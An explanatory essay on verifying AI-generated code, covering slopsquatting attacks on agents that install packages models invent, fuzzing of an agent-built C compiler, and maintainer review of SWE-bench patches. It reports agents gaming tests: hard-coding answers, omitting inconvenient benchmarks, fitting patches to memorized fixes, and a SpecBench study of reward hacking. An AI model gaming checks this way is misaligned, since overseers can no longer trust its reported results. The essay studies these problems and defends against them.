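The early cases were demonstrations. Bar Lanyado, then a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models' installation instructions included `huggingface-cli`, a real tool that comes in a package with another name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the wrong name. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, Lanyado reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, after using a second dummy package to estimate how many came from automated scanners. Installation instructions in a repository from the Chinese company Alibaba included the package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads and notes that their cause is unclear. People may have typed the obvious name without help from a model.

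The npm package `react-codeshift` has a clearer history. A model seems to have merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced the name to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 AI-written *skills*, which are files of instructions for agents. Others copied the files, and the name appeared in 237 repositories by the time Eriksen registered it on January 14, 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports one to four downloads a day after an initial burst from scanners, and attributes these daily downloads to agents following the instructions. Download counts can't confirm who ran the command. The package was an empty placeholder, and nobody was harmed.

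By August 2026, attackers had put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that models invent, according to Loupia (2026) in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. The packages ran as soon as a program imported them, then fetched software that steals data and gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The number of uploads does not show how many agents or people installed the packages.

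The same month, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) described a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. An agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. The firm requires people to check every package an AI recommends, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. The account is secondhand and doesn't name the package. Churilov's evidence is firmer. Someone published malware under one of the 2,282 invented names, and npm later removed it. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Attackers do register such names, but well-documented cases of damage from an agent installing one are much harder to find.

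### What each defense establishes

One defense is to check that a package exists before installing it. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a program that does this for each dependency an agent declares. When they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, it complied, and YUL blocked the change. Such a check is stronger than an instruction to the model because the agent can't skip it. But YUL accepts any name that exists, as long as the declaration allows the latest release, so it would have let the package through if an attacker had registered that name.

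Even a package that isn't malicious can be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented package names, and all four existed on PyPI. A model may suggest one of them, `tabula`, for extracting tables from PDF files, which is what `tabula-py` does. `tabula` formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

| Defense | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
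|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | The name exists | Who owns it and what it does |
| Lockfile, a record of each package's exact version and digital fingerprint | Later installs get the same files as the first | Whether the first choice was right |
| Approved list | Somebody has accepted this package | How carefully they looked, and whether later versions are safe |
| Minimum age | The release has been public for, say, a week | Whether anybody examined it in that time |
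| Signed provenance | Which source code and build system produced the package | Whether the people behind them are honest |
| Malware database | Nobody has listed the package as malicious | Whether it is malicious but new |

A lockfile protects against somebody swapping the files later, but if the agent locks an attacker's package, every colleague who installs from that lockfile gets the same malware. Provenance has a similar limit, since an attacker can publish the source code of a malicious package and sign it correctly. The publishing system can fail too. In October 2026, Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* described a weakness in the system that lets projects publish to npm straight from their build servers.

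A minimum age suits this attack better, because an attacker's package is often new. A one-week minimum would have blocked `react-codeshift` for its first week, and it would have blocked the package in the Softjourn case if that package was as new as its repository. It would not have blocked `tabula`. A minimum age also delays security fixes and conflicts with YUL, which requires the latest release, even one published an hour ago. A team that wants both a minimum age and quick security fixes has to let urgent fixes skip the wait, preferably only for packages it already uses.

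Of the defenses in the table, only an approved list directly addresses whether a package is the one the project needs, and only if the person who approves it checks this. Agents can't yet do that check reliably. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) put wrong package names into setup instructions and tested nine combinations of model and agent software. The agents caught crude misspellings in nearly every run. For plausible alternative spellings, the best combinations caught all 30 and the worst caught 2. Across the name tests, agents installed the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those cases they noticed the problem afterwards, when a malicious package could already have run its code.

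A person can approve packages by hand even when they can't read all the code, because the list of packages a project depends on directly is short. The full list is longer, since those packages depend on others. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 others. A person can approve the direct dependencies and rely on the lockfile, the age limit and the malware database for the rest.

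The check also has to cover every route to the registry. The skill files with `react-codeshift` used `npx`, a command that downloads and runs a package without adding it to the project's dependency list or lockfile. A reviewer who read only the dependency list and lockfile would not have seen the name. A company can prevent such installs by running its own registry of approved packages and blocking the agent's access to public registries.

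## Claude's C Compiler: what fuzzing found after the tests passed

The tests in the last section could not detect a package that steals passwords. Even thousands of tests can also miss ordinary mistakes in the code they check. In early 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a C compiler that passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build a working copy of Linux. When people tried it on randomly generated programs, it incorrectly compiled about one in seven of the programs from one generator.

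### Sixteen agents in a loop

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see how large a project Claude could finish without supervision. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how he ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 at once without internet access, each in a loop that started a new session when the last one ended. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000.

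The compiler could build Linux for three processor families. On ordinary PCs it needed some help from GCC, the standard free C compiler, because the agents' version of one piece of startup code was over 60 KB and Linux allows 32 KB. Real programs also served as tests. According to the project's own description, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the database PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests when built with the compiler.

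Carlini put most of the work into the tests. An agent left alone will work to pass whatever tests it is given, so Carlini thinks the verifier has to be "nearly perfect" to keep the agent from solving the wrong problem. Carlini collected good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added a check that rejected such changes.

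Compiling Linux was harder to divide among the 16 agents. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures to work on, but the kernel gives a single pass-or-fail result, so the agents all kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's work. Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the agent gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again until it found the source of the failure. Each agent could then work on different files.

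Carlini did not treat the result as finished. The project's description advises people not to use the compiler, because nobody has validated it.

### Lattner's objection

Chris Lattner created LLVM, the main free alternative to GCC, and its C compiler, Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the project a milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thinks the agents made several design choices to pass tests, where a person would have built something more general.

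Lattner's most serious example concerns system headers, the files that tell a C program what the operating system provides, which are much messier than ordinary code. He writes that "it appears" the compiler doesn't read them properly and instead has the things its tests need written directly into it. This example is uncertain, because the project's description says the compiler relies on the system's headers. His prediction that the compiler would not generalize well beyond its test suite is easier to test, because anyone can give it programs that the tests did not include.

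### Writing valid programs at random

To fuzz a compiler, a tester needs generated programs as inputs, because the compiler would reject nearly all random text at the first line. A good generator produces programs that compile and that each have only one correct result.

The second requirement is difficult in C. The language leaves some operations *undefined*, such as dividing by zero or adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large to store. If a program does one of these, the standard allows any result, so a strange result doesn't show that the compiler has a bug. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behavior.

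Two fuzzers from John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah handle this differently. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which builds a program from the top down, choosing at random among the statements and expressions that C's grammar allows at each point. Csmith checks that each new fragment is safe, for example that a pointer still refers to something valid, and discards it if it isn't. It also wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check the numbers first. The finished program combines its variables into a single number, a checksum, and prints it.

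The newer fuzzer is YARPGen. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) argues that Csmith's safety checks hide patterns that would otherwise trigger compiler optimizations, where many bugs are. YARPGen avoids most such checks by computing the value of every variable as it writes the program. If an addition would overflow, it writes a subtraction instead. Computing these values is practical because version 1, which Regehr used on Claude's compiler, normally writes no loops.

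### Knowing the right answer

Csmith can't determine what its programs should print, so its users rely on differential testing, as Keeter did with the two versions of the simulated processor. They compile each generated program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If two compilers give the same checksum and a third gives a different one, the third compiler is probably wrong.

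Comparing compilers' outputs won't reveal a bug if the compilers share it. Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, so the risk seems small for independently written compilers. It may be larger for Claude's compiler. Lattner believes that Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust, and a bug copied from either one would not show up in a comparison with the original.

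YARPGen has already calculated the values, so it could write the expected answer into each program. Its creators generally use differential testing anyway, because that answer becomes wrong as soon as someone shortens the program to find the bug.

Most software has no second version to compare with. *Property-based testing* can still check it on generated inputs. The tester writes down something that must be true of every correct result, and a tool looks for an input that violates it. For the shop's `page_count`, nobody has to know how many pages 4,711 items need. All the items must fit, and the last page must not be empty:

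```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(1, 10_000), st.integers(1, 100))
def test_page_count(items, per_page):
    pages = page_count(items, per_page)
    assert pages * per_page >= items         # everything fits
    assert (pages - 1) * per_page < items    # no empty last page
```

The last line fails whenever the items fill their pages exactly, as 20 items do at ten per page. The earlier tests, with 7 and 25 items, missed this. If the tool, Hypothesis, drew its numbers evenly, about one pair in 19 would expose the mistake, so a run of 100 pairs would miss it only about 0.5% of the time.

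Agents can also write these tests. Anthropic had one write them for popular Python libraries, including NumPy and Pandas, and it found hundreds of potential bugs. People reviewed each one before reporting it. This review matters because an agent can assume a property that the library isn't guaranteed to have, and the test then fails on correct code.

### Shrinking the evidence

A generated program that exposes a bug is usually far too long to understand. In one experiment with Csmith, programs of about 81 KB found the most bugs. A reduction tool shortens them automatically. It deletes or simplifies a piece, then runs a script that checks whether the compilers still disagree. It keeps the change if they do and otherwise undoes it. It repeats this until no further change works, typically leaving a few lines.

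One program that Regehr reduced this way does little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3. It should print 1,119,164,001, but Claude's compiler compiled it incorrectly.

Reducing a test program can make it invalid. If the tool deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program's behavior becomes undefined, and compilers may disagree without any of them being wrong. When this happened to Regehr, the agent fixing the bugs tried to repair a fault that didn't exist and, in his words, "did go badly wrong". He noticed and threw the work away. An agent working alone might have kept it, just as an agent broke a correct `page_count` because of a mistaken test.

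### Eleven bugs

The first fuzzing results appeared in a report on the project's GitHub page. Claude's compiler *miscompiled* 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning it translated them without reporting an error into programs that did the wrong thing. Regehr (2026) read the report and wanted to know how wrong the compiler was.

The rates don't apply to ordinary software, because generated programs are long and full of odd arithmetic, so each gives a compiler many chances to fail. But at the Csmith rate, 20 generated programs would have been enough to expose at least one miscompilation about 95% of the time.

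Regehr ran YARPGen until the compiler failed, reduced the program and gave it to OpenAI's agent Codex, with GCC and LLVM as references. Codex fixed the bug and added a test for it, then Regehr ran YARPGen again. Fixing each bug before continuing saves time because fuzzers can get "stuck" triggering the same bug in new ways, as SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* explains.

| | Csmith | YARPGen |
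|---|---|---|
| How it avoids undefined behavior | Analyzes each fragment and adds safety checks | Calculates every value and replaces unsafe operations |
| Some features that the published versions leave out | Strings, recursion, function pointers | Function calls, pointer arithmetic, strings |
| Miscompiled at first | 14 of 101 | 5 of 101 |
| Miscompiled after 11 fixes | 0 of about 200,000 | 0 of about 200,000 |

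After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight without finding anything. Regehr then ran Csmith for a night, with the same result. The Csmith run is better evidence because Codex had worked only from YARPGen's failures, which made Csmith a held-out test, and because Csmith had originally found failures more often. However, the two fuzzers come from the same research group and concentrate on similar parts of a compiler, so they may miss some of the same bugs.

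Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialized to its tests for anyone to repair. Eleven small changes were enough to repair it for these programs, which counts against the strongest reading of Lattner's prediction. This result doesn't settle Lattner's complaint about headers, because Csmith mainly tests the middle stages of a compiler. Yang and colleagues call Csmith "rather poor" at finding gaps in standards conformance.

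### A constant with the wrong sign

Going by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs confused the size or the sign of whole numbers. One of the simplest concerned the constant `-8u`. The `u` makes the number *unsigned*, so it can't be negative. C normally stores it in 32 bits, and counting down past zero wraps round to the largest possible value, as on a car's odometer. The value of `-8u` is therefore 2^32 − 8, or 4,294,967,288. A program that depends on this might contain:

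```c
long n = -8u;
printf("%ld\n", n);   // should print 4294967288 on 64-bit Linux
```

A compiler calculates constants like this one before the program runs. Claude's compiler always used signed arithmetic for this, which could give −8. In 32 bits, −8 and 4,294,967,288 have the same bit pattern, so the mistake has no effect in much code. It matters when the program divides the number, compares it with another or copies it into a larger variable. The variable `n` has 64 bits, where the two values differ, so the program could print −8. Compiling the same lines with GCC and comparing the output would reveal the error.

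Rust's compiler had accepted the faulty code because −8 is a valid number, and the test suites had missed the bug too. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed suites contain too little unusual code. Measuring coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute, might not have revealed the problem either, because tests can execute a line repeatedly without using the number that makes it fail. When Yang and colleagues added Csmith's programs to the existing suites for GCC and LLVM, coverage hardly rose, even though those programs found bugs that the suites had missed.

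Regehr considers the 11 bugs basic errors, the kind people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard closely. He doesn't recall his group ever finding a bug like these in GCC. He hasn't tried to understand Codex's fixes and knows only that they seem to work.

### What 200,000 clean runs establish

Suppose that a compiler miscompiles a share *p* of the programs that a fuzzer writes. The chance that *n* of them all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

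(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. With 200,000 clean runs it gives 0.0015%, or about one program in 67,000. If the true failure rate were higher, 200,000 runs would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The bound applies directly to Csmith, which Regehr ran once on the repaired compiler. With YARPGen, he kept fixing bugs until a night passed without failures, so up to 12 versions of the compiler had a chance to pass by luck. This is the problem of retries again, but allowing for all 12 versions raises the bound only to about 0.0027%.

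Fuzzing can still miss rare bugs. Livinskii and colleagues observed that one bug might affect 1% of generated programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%. A run of 200,000 programs would almost certainly expose the two more common bugs but miss the rarest 82% of the time. A 95% chance of finding the rarest would take about 3 million programs, or 15 nights at Regehr's pace.

A fuzzer can't expose a bug that its programs can't trigger, however many nights it runs, because *p* counts only the kind of programs it generates. For example, C's `_Atomic` keyword marks data that several parts of a program may change at the same time. Claude's compiler accepts the keyword but ignores it, according to the project's description. A program that relied on `_Atomic` could corrupt its data, yet the compiler could pass every Csmith and YARPGen test, since neither published version generates code that uses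 the keyword.

Fuzzers therefore *saturate*, meaning that after a while a generator finds very few new bugs in a given compiler. Livinskii and colleagues stress that this happens because the generator is biased, rather than because few bugs remain. After Csmith had apparently saturated on GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found many bugs in them, and YARPGen later found more than 220 in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. Once a fuzzer has saturated, switching to a different one is usually more useful than running the same one for another month.

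An AI system can also serve as the different method. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer with a bug-finding system that uses a language model, both of which Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system found 45, with a 25% overlap. Groß notes that this way of counting tends to understate the overlap, and a separate experiment put it at roughly 60%. On either figure, each method found vulnerabilities that the other missed.

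Compilers are unusually easy to fuzz for wrong answers because their output can be compared with that of other good compilers. Other software is harder to fuzz this way. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, which rarely causes a failure that automated tools detect. For example, `page_count` doesn't crash on 20 items, so catching its bug required somebody to write down that the last page must not be empty.

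### Programs that should not compile

A C compiler must also report certain mistakes in the programs it compiles. Neither fuzzer tests this, because both generate only valid programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does test it. The paper is mainly about agents that game tests, but an appendix gives results for Claude's compiler on the benchmark's C compiler task. The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests, which cover single features of C, and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests.

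Almost all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests that contain invalid C. For example, Claude's compiler accepted a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, and code that stores the text "hello" in a variable for decimal numbers.

The 83.3% pass rate overstates how well the compiler does on new tests, because half of the held-out tests (150) come from GCC's "torture" suite, which Carlini's agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest. And since it passed over 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs, it must have accepted most of the invalid programs.

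An agent that used this compiler to check its own C code would get false passes. For a call like the one in the test, which has too many arguments, the chance *b* that the check misses the mistake is 1.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a review by an experienced compiler writer, had found the same weakness in February. The reviewer blames the training data, because published code nearly always compiles and so contains few of these mistakes. Zhao and colleagues blame the torture suite, which checks only that correct programs give correct output, not that incorrect ones produce errors. Both explanations could be true, but the second problem is easier to fix. The reviewer points to a free collection of tests for the 80 parts of the C standard that require a compiler to report mistakes.

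The requirement is in the C standard, but the tests never covered it, which makes this an evaluation gap. Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking, which seems too strong here because nothing suggests that the agents avoided a task they knew about.

They also describe the project differently from Carlini:

| | Carlini and the project's description | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100,000 lines | 186,000 lines |
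| Supervision | A person wrote tests but never worked alongside the agents | Continuous human supervision |
| GCC torture suite | 99% | All tests passed |

Both reported sizes may be right. Shape of Code puts the source at 106,000 lines, but its figures of 351 files and an average of 531 lines per file give about 186,000. One count may leave out comments and blank lines. The torture-suite results could come from different versions, because the agents kept changing the compiler after Carlini's post. Carlini is the better authority on supervision because he ran the project. His account weakens Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that even careful human guidance leaves such a gap, since he guided the agents almost entirely through the tests, and the gap was in those tests.

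### Leaving the agent less freedom

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) generalizes from this experience. An *executable oracle* is a program that checks or measures some aspect of an agent's work, such as a test suite, a fuzzer or a speed benchmark. Regehr thinks agents can't be trusted with any aspect that nobody measures, so developers should measure as many as they can and let the agent run the tools itself. He argues that Claude's compiler would not have had its miscompilation bugs if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen from the start. (He now counts 34 bugs, without explaining the difference from the 11 in his earlier post.) Codex's quick repairs make his claim plausible, at least for the bugs that the fuzzers can find.

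The agents also neglected speed. The compiler contains elaborate code for optimizing programs, yet Carlini reports that its output is less efficient than what GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Regehr suggests counting the instructions that each compiled program executes and showing the agent GCC's count for comparison, though he says he is only guessing that this would have worked.

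An agent can game a single measure. Regehr has seen agents omit inconvenient benchmarks and hard-code the answers to particular tests. He recommends pairs of oracles that penalize opposite faults. In one project, Codex wrote functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about a number before the program runs, for instance that its last bit is always 0. Such a function should be *sound*, meaning that every fact it reports is true, and *precise*, meaning that it reports as many facts as possible. A function that reports nothing is sound but useless, and one that reports false facts can look precise. Regehr gave Codex a tool for checking each quality, and it produced better functions than any he had seen in a real compiler, though they were rather long because he had not limited their length.

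Giving the agents the fuzzers would make a clean run weaker evidence, because the agents would fit the compiler to those fuzzers. They couldn't memorize the answers, since every program is new, but they could still neglect the kinds of program the fuzzers never generate. Regehr's experiment suggests that a team can avoid this problem by letting the agent work with one generator and keeping another for deciding whether to accept the result.

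Regehr also lists qualities for which he knows no good oracle. The main one is architecture, the way a program divides into parts. An agent wrote JustHTML, a parser for web pages, against a large existing test suite. It "painted itself into a corner" with a poor design, and its developer had to direct the restructuring by hand. Another agent, asked for a small addition to LLVM, included an elaborate system for coordinating simultaneous tasks in code that does only one thing at a time. Fuzzers find some security holes but may miss incorrect use of an encryption library. Regehr concludes that code from the agents of early 2026 is generally unsuitable where security or ease of maintenance matters.

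Claude's compiler has architectural faults of this kind. Lattner found that its optimizer works by rereading the text of the finished assembly code, whereas a conventional compiler would use a structured internal form. A fuzzer would not detect this as long as the output was correct. The design makes the compiler harder to change, which may partly explain why Carlini's agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones late in the project.

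## SWE-bench patches that pass the tests but not human review

A person who reads the code can notice design faults like those in Claude's C Compiler. In an open-source project, that person is usually a *maintainer*, who reviews each proposed change (a *pull request*) and either merges it into the project or asks for more work. The best-known scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench, a benchmark that omits this review and counts a bug as fixed when a set of tests passes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches (sets of code changes) that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers turned down more than half, according to results METR published in March 2026.

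### How a fixed bug becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from problems that people had already solved. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that a maintainer had merged, that resolved an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. A pull request became a task only if at least one of those tests failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

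The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch without seeing the tests that will judge it. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests, and the patch has to pass all of them:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch solves the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both times. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

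If `page_count` were a SWE-bench task, a fail-to-pass test might check that 20 items at ten per page give two pages, and a pass-to-pass test might check that 25 items give three. An agent that deleted the `+ 1` would pass the first test and fail the second. An agent that dropped the extra page only when the number of items was a multiple of ten would pass both, but the function would still be wrong for a shop that shows 12 items per page.

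Most tasks have little protection against that kind of half-fix. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test determines whether the agent has solved the problem.

The original benchmark also contained vague task descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The best model solved 2% of SWE-bench in 2023, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% by February 2026. A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, applies the same method to longer tasks, 731 of which are public.

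### What four maintainers accepted

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch. They reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would real contributions, except that METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

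The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. Reviewers disagree about quality, so METR didn't expect any agent to reach 100% either. It divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, which sets the human patches at 100%.

METR's published averages imply that, of every 100 agent attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23, a gap of 35 points. If maintainers accept only 68% of patches that deserve merging, 23 acceptances correspond to about 34 deserving patches (23 / 0.68), and the gap shrinks to 24 points. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. With these rounded averages, the adjusted share is 24 out of 58, or 41%.

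We can also use these numbers to estimate *b*, the chance that unacceptable code passes the check. Of 100 attempts, 66 did not deserve merging and 24 of those passed, so *b* is about 0.36. The strict check in the earlier examples did much better, passing only one wrong solution in ten. But "wrong" here means that a maintainer would refuse the patch, and many refused patches worked.

The division by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, the 23 acceptances would correspond to only about 30 good patches, and the gap would be 28 points. The comparison with human patches also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments before it is merged.

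The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could be due to either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

### Broken function and poor style

When maintainers rejected a patch, METR asked them for the main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs. Others fixed it but broke something else. A third group worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons are evaluation gaps, because tests could have covered the requirements these patches broke. Poor style is usually a requirement gap, because few projects write down everything their maintainers care about.

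The types of failure varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, though many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only style problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in style. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on style than the Anthropic models.

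To check whether reviewers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that threshold. The agents' success rate was still roughly half their test score, so small fixes would not have made most of the rejected patches mergeable.

More tests would catch some of the broken patches. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of such attempts, describes an audit called PatchDiff of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running every test the developers had written, instead of the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 wrong patches, or 8%. PatchDiff also used differential testing to compare each patch with the human fix on generated inputs, and found 260 patches that behaved differently. People examined 77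 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Comparing code with an old version of Bun or a second C compiler usually gives a clear answer, but a human bug fix often makes incidental changes that the issue didn't ask for, and a patch that does something else may be just as good.

The program that reads SWE-bench's test output sometimes misreported the results of existing tests. UTBoost, an early audit, corrected this program and added new tests. According to Wu and colleagues, correcting the program alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

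Style is harder to test, but parts of it can be checked automatically once somebody writes them down. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks from reviewers' comments on real pull requests, each with separate tests for the function and for the reviewer's constraint. Agents running on four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34%) violated the reviewer's constraint.

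### Newer models and a harder standard

METR cautions that its study doesn't show that the agents can't write mergeable code, because they got no feedback, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also had no *continuous integration*, the automatic tests and linting that a project normally runs on every pull request. METR could only tell them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

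The study can't show whether later models have closed the gap. Test scores rose about ten points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, which would mean the gap was growing. But the difference falls to about four points a year, with a standard error of 12, when only models that led the field at release are included.

The closest follow-up, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), cites METR's experiments as evidence that passing tests is too low a bar, but it uses different tasks and a different way of judging patches. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what would make them refuse a patch. Programs and language models, rather than maintainers, then check each patch against those criteria. A patch that fails any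 essential criterion scores zero, and the others earn points for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

These scores can't be compared with METR's because Cognition deliberately chose difficult tasks. They do show that a model released well after those METR tested still wrote some patches that worked but didn't meet maintainers' standards.

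One of the tasks shows why a maintainer might refuse code that works. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8's code printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the right text either way, so a test of the output can't reveal the problem. But if somebody later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will arrive there.

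### Correct patches that the tests reject

SWE-bench's tests can also reject patches that a maintainer would accept. METR had its maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. METR used this to justify treating every failed patch as a bad one. However, it had not picked the 31 patches at random, and with so few issues, even a true wrongful rejection rate of 19% would be compatible with the result.

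OpenAI found serious faults far more often in the tasks that models kept failing. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the task description did not mention.

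An example of the first kind comes from pylint, a linter for Python. The task is to make one of pylint's tools read type declarations when it draws diagrams. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests check any of its code. An example of the second kind comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where one pull request fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

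OpenAI responded by recommending SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, including some whose tests are too weak, and withdraws the recommendation. Datacurve, a data company that publishes a rival benchmark, measured separately how often tests accept wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve had a language model judge whether agents' patches for 30 random tasks solved the problem, then compared those judgments with the test results.

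Before any of these audits, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. The results look contradictory until one sees how differently each group chose its sample:

| Who checked | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 Verified tasks that none of the five leading systems solved | 14 invalid tasks, which suggests 5–10% of the whole benchmark |
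| METR | 27 Verified issues with patches that had failed | One issue where the tests rejected an acceptable patch |
| OpenAI | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% with serious faults |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks | About 30% broken |
| Datacurve | Agents' patches for 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time |

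Bad tests are more common among the tasks that good models fail, so 59.4% is far too high for the benchmark as a whole. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up about 16% of the 500, which is still more than Brand and Denain's estimate. METR's figure is lower partly because it counts only patches that maintainers would accept, so it leaves out cases where an unfair test rejects a patch that was wrong anyway.

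The two kinds of error can partly cancel in a score, but anyone using the code still has to deal with the wrong patches that passed. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and the tests have Datacurve's error rates. It would pass about 46% of the tasks with correct patches and 3% with wrong ones. Its 49% score would understate its ability, but about 7% of its passing patches would be wrong.

Stronger tests can increase false rejections. SWE-ABS, another project that Wu and colleagues review, generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified using the human patch as a guide. Its developers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behavior of the human patch. The revised tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

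Unfair tests also favor a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests for the web framework Django required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce details of human fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

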